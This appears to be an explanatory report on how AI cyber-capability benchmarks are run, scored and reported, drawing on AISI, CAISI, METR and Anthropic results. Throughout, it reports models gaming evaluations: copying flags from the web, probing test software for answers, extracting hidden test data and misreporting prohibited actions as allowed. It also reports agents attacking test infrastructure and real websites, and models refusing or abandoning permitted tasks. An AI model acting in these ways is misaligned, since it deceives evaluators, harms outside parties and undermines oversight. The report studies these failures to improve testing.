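The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each of the five models attempted to cheat in some of its 475 runs without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). With 475 runs, chance can move each rate by two or three percentage points, so it could explain the order of the three GPT models. Common shortcuts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

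These rates cover attempts at cheating, whether or not they worked, so they don't show how many recorded solves were false.

AISI used another language model as a monitor to search the transcripts for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have overlooked some cases. The test may also underestimate how much the monitor missed, since the cases that people find first are likely to be the obvious ones.

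AISI says it also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review makes the results more trustworthy than unreviewed scores. But reviewers can only exclude cheating they recognise, and outsiders can't repeat the review because the tasks are private.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said that a prohibited action was allowed. Their written reasoning was also of limited use for detecting cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases.

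### How much do shortcuts raise a score?

In 2025, CAISI searched its older test logs for successful cheating. NIST reports that at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a solve that depended on cheating. The figure was 4.8% for CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known flaws in real software. In the CVE-Bench cases, the agents produced the effect the scoring program checked for without using the flaw the task was about. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common. Every model CAISI checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

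In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more successful cheating. They gave 22 models web search and ran each once on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under each of three instructions.

| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| A rule against it | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
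| A detailed rule and a threat of automatic failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The middle row covers only 21 models, because one model ended its attempts without doing anything.

The 37.1% is a share of passes, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures. The 78 passes counted as cheating make up 15.4% of all attempts, still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Part of the remaining gap comes from a broader definition of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or its contest, even if the agent didn't find a solution, so some of the 78 passes may have been genuine solves.

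Without a rule, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating and say it inflated some scores as much as fivefold. That probably overstates how far the raw scores exceed the models' ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to solve the task properly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks without a rule, 11 of them by cheating. With the ordinary rule, it solved 20 without cheating, so it was able to solve at least eight of those 11 properly.

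The models' clean solve rate under the strictest rule, 34.4%, is a better estimate of their ability. By that measure, the original 41.5% was about 7 points too high, which is roughly half the gap. Results for single models are much less certain. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

Adding a rule to the prompt takes almost no effort, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strictest version. The rules mostly discouraged web searches, which fell from 161 attempts to 25. Attempts to find the answer in the test environment rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Removing the answer from the environment is therefore safer than telling the agent not to look for it.

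### How to count a cheated attempt

Testers who find a false success must decide how to count it. In a hypothetical test, an agent makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task properly twice, fails three times and gets the flag by cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if the testers count the cheated attempts as failures, 70% if they count them as successes, and 40% if they exclude them, which leaves two successes in five attempts.

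Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent would have failed without the shortcut, which was mostly untrue of Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving them out assumes that the agent is equally likely to cheat whether or not it could have solved the task. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 40% is too high. Running the task again with the shortcut closed would test these assumptions, and is one of the comparisons that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends.

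This choice greatly affected the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model on its software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
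|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

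METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR used software tasks, but cheating on two or three of the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite could distort a time horizon in the same way.

### Failures that don't show a lack of skill

A refusal counts as a failure, and refusals can be common. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks. One model, which AISI doesn't name, didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly said it couldn't comply, usually by entering the refusal in the tool for submitting flags. It used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. AISI concluded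 that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

Refusals affect a result differently depending on whether they are spread across all tasks or concentrated on some. Suppose a model would solve any task in half its attempts if it never refused. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, its measured success rate is 35%, but its chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) is still about 99%, which hides the refusals almost completely. If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, its success rate is again 35%, but its pass@10 can be at most 70%, and the shortfall looks like a lack of skill.

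Three other models gave up partway through some tasks. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and then stopped using their tools. The scaffold automatically prompted them to continue, which used up part of the token budget. The newest model from each of the two developers rarely did this. However, AISI still saw outright refusals when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026.

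In other cases, the fault is in the task. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) examined 206 tasks from the NYU collection of university contest problems and found that 26 needed repair. Five were in the wrong category, and the other 21 had missing files, incomplete materials or a faulty setup. If all 21 had been impossible to solve, a perfect agent would have scored 90%.

An impossible task can also encourage cheating. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it had no solution, and the model tried so persistently to get into AISI's own test systems that it set off a security alert. Such a fault can therefore produce a false failure if the model follows the rules, or a false success if it cheats.

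### When the scoring is wrong

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the software around a model can change its score. The audit ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. The benchmarks are question-answering tests, not CTF tasks, and most of the faults the audit found arose in getting an answer from the model or reading that answer.

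On the SecEval benchmark, the test software limited GPT-5.4's answers to five tokens. The service running the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few that happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. When Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

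A reader who saw only GPT-5.4's 0.3% score could have concluded that it knew almost nothing about security, when it had answered no questions. This differs from a budget cut-off, where an agent runs out of tokens on a long task.

Faulty scoring can also raise a result. On another test, the scoring software could read only two of 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4. Both were correct, and the software ignored the unreadable answers, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% once Berriche and colleagues had standardised the prompts, settings and scoring.

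CTF scoring is simpler because the program only has to find one short string, but CTF testers also have to decide which attempts to count. They can reasonably exclude an attempt interrupted by an unrelated fault, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Excluding every attempt that ended without a readable answer would be a mistake, because struggling agents may produce more of them.

A scoring program can accept bad work even when the agent hasn't cheated. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed a programming task even though it put its work in a new file instead of the required one. The paper classes this as an unearned pass caused by a weak check.

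### How testers review transcripts

Transcripts are often too long for people to read in full, so testers increasingly use language models to search them, but these models make errors too. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. They added a simple program that searched for suspicious words and commands. Where the two results differed, they had the AI reviewer check again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

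CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases the reviewers miss. CAISI also uses several AI reviewers at once. When they disagree, a rule may be unclear. CAISI found that it had never told its agents not to look up Cybench solutions online, and that one of its rules forbade research it considered legitimate. Correcting the rules reduced false alarms.

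Simple checks can help too. AISI first noticed the extent of its refusal problem because many of one model's transcripts were about the same unusual length. Using a language model to answer one question about every message in 90 failed attempts cost AISI about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per question, or less if the successful attempts were shorter.

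Testers need to review successes as well as failures. AISI's first manual review covered only failed attempts, which was a sensible way to look for refusals and broken tools but could not have found a copied flag. Many developers don't report such reviews for their cyber results. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at publications from seven developers, four of which described cyber tests, and found no mention of auditing those tests for cheating.

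### Should agents have internet access?

Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up the answer, but it makes the test less realistic. Human attackers can download tools and read documentation, and contest players normally begin with a web search. CAISI found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install software. Under a complete ban, an agent can fail because it lacks a common program, even though it might have succeeded in a real attack.

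Internet access can greatly change an agent's score. Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing agent, and its success rate on the NYU tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. The rest of the improvement may include legitimate research, so neither score cleanly measures what the agent could do on a new task with internet access. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

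Open internet access can also put outsiders at risk. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents with open internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an AISI cyber test in July 2026. A faulty setup can create the same risk in a test meant to be offline. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration error connected one of Irregular's CTF tests to the internet, and that a model then broke into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name.

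Testers can give agents limited internet access. CAISI lets agents install software and visit an approved list of sites during cyber tests, but keeps its programming tests offline. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring during the tests and further checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Evaluators can also use tasks with no published solutions. Lee and colleagues built a system that enters agents in live contests, where a search can turn up useful techniques but normally no finished solution. Their agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the NYU tasks. Some of that difference may be because the live challenges were harder, rather than because the agents had memorised or copied answers to the NYU tasks. An agent with internet access could also still harm outsiders during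 a live contest, so it would need network controls and someone watching the test.

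## How are results reported, and when can they be compared?

Two testers who use the same benchmark rarely run it exactly the same way. One may leave out tasks that won't start, allow more attempts, raise the limits or correct the scoring, yet both publish their results under the benchmark's name. Cybench is a good example because several organisations have published scores on it.

### Cybench scores since 2024

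The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved only tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes. The Cybench leaderboard lists the longest first solve time among the tasks each model solved, next to the share of tasks it solved. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt.

Anthropic publishes its scores in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table draws on Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It also includes a run by Alias Robotics that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report.

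| Tester | Tasks | Attempts per task | Limits per attempt | Scaffold | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 40 | 1 | 15 rounds | Cybench's own agent | GPT-4o 12.5% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 39 | 30, averaged | none stated | Kali Linux, code editor, terminal | Opus 4.5 82%, Sonnet 4.5 60% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 37 | 30, averaged | none stated | the same | Opus 4.6 93%, Opus 4.5 79% |
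| Alias Robotics, 2026 | 33 | 3, one success is enough | 300 interactions, plus 245 minutes and $40 per task | presumably CAI, its own framework | Opus 4.5 82%, Opus 4.6 73% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 35 | 10 for Mythos Preview, 30 for the others, averaged | none stated | adds a tool for writing out thoughts | Mythos Preview 100%, Opus 4.6 100%, Opus 4.5 89% |

Anthropic has published three scores for Opus 4.5, first 82%, then 79%, and most recently 89%. The 89% comes from an online transcription of a chart in the Mythos Preview card, where Anthropic explains that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong. The change from 37 tasks in February to 35 in April may also have raised the score. If the 35 were all among the 37, dropping two tasks that Opus 4.5 always failed would have raised its score from 79% to about 84% at most, so at least five points of the increase probably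 come from the corrected grading. Mythos Preview's 100% is 18 points above the first score published for Opus 4.5, but only 11 points above the corrected one.

Mythos Preview's perfect score also excludes five of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5%. Anthropic attributes the omissions to infrastructure constraints but doesn't name the tasks, so readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview attempted the one with a first solve time of almost 25 hours.

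The Alias Robotics and Anthropic results differ on which Claude model is better. Opus 4.6 also scored much lower in the Alias Robotics run, although extra attempts can only help a model when one success is enough. The choice of tasks can't explain the lower score. Opus 4.6 failed nine of the 33 tasks in the Alias Robotics run, but Anthropic had left out only three of Cybench's 40 tasks in February, so Opus 4.6 had solved at least six of those nine at least once in Anthropic's 30 attempts. More likely causes are the scaffold, the limits and the safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic strengthened when it released Opus 4.6. Alias Robotics was also testing its own models, one of which came second with 25 tasks, so it had more reason to build a scaffold that suited them.

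A dollar limit lets cheaper models do more work. AISI paid roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on a cyber range, and estimates that the same number of tokens would cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $40 would buy about 47 million tokens for the Claude models and about 3.4 billion for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though a limit of 300 interactions would normally stop an agent long before it used that many.

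Cybench can no longer show whether one leading model is better than another. Anthropic called it saturated in February 2026 and questioned in April whether to keep reporting CTF results. By September, the summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 named four other cyber tests, all involving flaws in real software. Scores on those tests can't be compared with earlier Cybench scores, because there is no way to convert the share of browser bugs a model exploits into the share of CTF challenges it would solve.

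### Scores by difficulty tier

Scores for a single difficulty tier can change from one set of results to the next. In the results AISI published in April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A few weeks later, AISI published new results for the same tier. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score had fallen by about four points, perhaps because AISI had changed the tasks or tested another version of the model. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. If each model made five attempts per task, these percentages require at least 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. With 21 tasks, GPT-5.5's lead would be three successes.

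Scores from different tiers may come from different token budgets. In April, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the two easier tiers and 50 million for the two harder ones. In July, when it compared open-weight models with closed ones, it used 2.5 million for all four. A model's expert score is therefore likely to be lower in July than in April, even if the model hasn't changed.

Tier names also mean different things to different testers. AISI bases its tiers on the experience a person would need. Anthropic's cards use SOLVE, a scale from Irregular that rates tasks from 0 to 10 on factors such as code complexity and how hard the exploit is to develop. Anthropic estimates, very roughly, that a "hard" task on this scale takes one person more than 4 hours. An AISI "practitioner" task could be easy, medium or hard by this standard.

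### Months behind the frontier

A lag in months is easier to understand than a difference in percentage points. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI matched leading open-weight models with older closed models of similar skill and put the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 months on CTF tasks in all four tiers, and it matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. It lagged by 7 months on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than CTF tasks.

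The figure of 4 to 7 months leaves out one poor result. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on CTF tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag there was therefore more than 7 months.

A given lag represents a larger gap in skill when the leading models are improving faster. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the leader's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long as that of a model 4 months behind and about 2.8 times as long as that of a model 7 months behind.

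AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But the measured lag only describes past progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a large jump in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, and GLM-5.2 didn't match them. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether or when open-weight models will repeat that jump. A defender who added four months to April and expected the danger to begin in August would be relying on a lag measured over an earlier period.

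### CAISI's rating scale

CAISI combines the results of several benchmarks into one score per model. Its method, like the one behind time horizons, is inspired by item response theory and accounts for how hard each task is. This lets CAISI compare models that attempted different sets of tasks.

A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For any gap between two models:

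ratio of odds = 10^(gap / 400)

A gap of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model.

| Weaker model's chance of success | Model 200 points ahead | Model 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, not ten times as many tasks solved. On tasks that the weaker model nearly always solves, the stronger model's success rate is only slightly higher.

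The formula can also convert success rates into a gap in points. GPT-5.5's 71.4% success rate on AISI's expert tasks equals odds of 2.5 to 1, and GPT-5.4's 52.4% equals odds of 1.1 to 1. The ratio of these odds is about 2.3, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 140 points. This assumes all the expert tasks are equally hard. If some are much harder than others, the true gap is larger, because tasks that both models always solve or always fail make their average success rates more similar.

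Using a single score means assuming that cyber skill is one quantity. If one model is better at exploiting browsers and another at cryptography, which one scores higher depends on how many tasks of each kind CAISI used.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

NIST published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI on 23 July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier, but its weights were not yet available to download. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model.

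| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given in the text |
| Bugs through which the model ran its own code | not given in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes tested the models on the same 41 browser bugs and the same simulated network, where each attempt was limited to the standard 100 million tokens. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

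Kimi K3's overall score on CAISI's scale has a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models also attempted tasks in other areas of security. The wide interval reflects the small number of tasks, but it may not fully reflect their narrow range. If Kimi K3 is much better or worse at exploiting browsers than at other security tasks, testing it on more browser bugs would narrow the interval without making the overall score more accurate.

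A token limit could put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens than other models to do the same work. The assessment reports Kimi K3's progress only at the 100-million-token limit, so readers can't tell whether it was still advancing when its attempts ended. The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts with different models. AISI estimates that $85 buys 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 and about 185 million with GLM-5.2.

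But a higher token limit wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled with plenty of its token budget left. The strongest models have also gained the most from extra tokens, so raising the limit for all models could put Kimi K3 further behind. Results at several token limits would show whether the gap narrows or widens.

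Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most capable public models. Its average progress is better evidence than its single success. In April, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same range with the same limit. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so by AISI's measure of lag, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier on this range.

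Comparing Kimi K3's ExploitBench score with another tester's results is riskier. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 31%, close to Kimi K3's 32%. The 31% counts milestones reached across three attempts, and Anthropic reminded the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Sonnet 5's average attempt reached 4.18 of the 16 milestones, or 26%. NIST's text omits the number of attempts per bug and whether Kimi K3 received reminders, so readers can't tell which of Sonnet 5's percentages to use.

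### What a report should state

Two publications give the most direct advice on reporting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends that testers show how the score changes with the amount of computation, compare old and new models over the same wide range of compute budgets, and state every choice about the procedure, including whether an agent can submit more than one answer and whether it learns that an answer was wrong.

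UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives advice from a network of government institutes that ran Cybench and another benchmark on two open models. It recommends trying different settings on a few tasks first, because increasing the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. It also recommends setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task was solvable. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

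These recommendations can conflict, because tuning the settings for each model shows its full ability, while identical settings make it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. A reasonable compromise is to tune each model within the same budget and publish the settings. The right token limit also changes over time. In the network's tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but AISI later found that newer models were still improving at 50 million.

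CAISI's advice on cheating adds transcript review to the list. Anthropic's reporting improved on several of these points between February and July 2026.

| What guidance asks for | Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Opus 5 card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the model attempted | number given for Cybench, omitted tasks not named | all 41 ExploitBench bugs, and the names of nine CyScenarioBench tasks |
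| Number of attempts | 30 | 5 on ExploitBench |
| Limits | none in the cyber section | 300 turns and 12 hours on ExploitBench |
| Results at several budgets | no | 2 and 6 hours on ExploitGym |
| Scaffold | tools listed | the benchmark's own, with changes listed |
| Refusals | monitored, no effect on performance found | safeguards switched off |
| Transcript review | checks for refusals only | an AI judge on ExploitGym |

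The February card also gives inconsistent counts of its challenges. Anthropic describes eight reverse-engineering challenges but reports that the model solved six out of six. It describes four network challenges but reports five out of five. Readers therefore can't tell which tasks these perfect scores cover.

ExploitGym is a collection of 869 known flaws in real software. An agent may reach the goal through a flaw other than the one the task is about, so an AI judge checks each success. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge. The benchmark's builders validated this kind of check against expert-reviewed transcripts, but a more lenient model would still approve more of its own work. Using the same judge for every model would remove that difference.

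ExploitGym's limits are also in clock time, which favours faster models. For example, the newest Claude models generate text up to 30% faster than their predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Letting others check the results is another safeguard. For an earlier set of ExploitBench results, Anthropic ran its own models and gave all the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the scores. A score verified this way is stronger evidence than one that only the developer has checked, though the verifiers still rely on the developer to hand over every attempt.

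OpenAI's cards tend to be shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. He was judging the card as a whole, not checking its cyber results item by item. Outside testers sometimes supply details of the procedure, as Irregular did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How far do scores carry over to real attacks?

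Most of these tests, including The Last Ones, have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI has since built Doing Life, a similar range with some basic defences. Every machine runs anti-virus software, older, less secure communication protocols are turned off, and the machines sign their messages so that an intruder can't alter them. Nobody watches the network or responds to attacks. Opus 5 solved The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, but no model AISI had tested by July 2026, including Opus 5, had solved Doing Life. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23.

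Tests on real software can also leave out defences. In Anthropic's test on version 147 of the Firefox browser, Claude Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, but the test removed the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do. A large number of attempts can also make results look more varied than they are. In the same test, almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash Anthropic had told it to start from. Its success rate therefore mostly measured how reliably it could exploit those two. Anthropic found that it could use only four different bugs in all.

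Tests can also understate the danger. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software and in many cases turned them into working exploits, with little human help. It also says it disrupted an espionage campaign that was partly automated with AI and, it believes, sponsored by a government. These cases show that some of the skills carry over to real targets, but not how much more successful an attacker becomes when a model's score rises by ten points. Nobody has published success rates for real attacks to compare with test scores.

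Another difficulty is that defenders use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack skills alone leave out the benefit to defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a web server can help an attacker break in or help the owner fix it first, and its CTF score is the same in either case. Whether attacks become more common depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly organisations install fixes. Anthropic tried to influence this by initially giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to secure their own software.

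Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, but acknowledge that these would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Two testers could therefore compare scores only if their teams of defenders were equally good.

Simulated defenders are easier to reproduce than real ones. Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees, some more careful about security than others, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. On nine of its challenges, the success rates were 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Sonnet 5. These scores are comparable because every model faces the same simulated staff, but real security teams may be harder or easier to get past.
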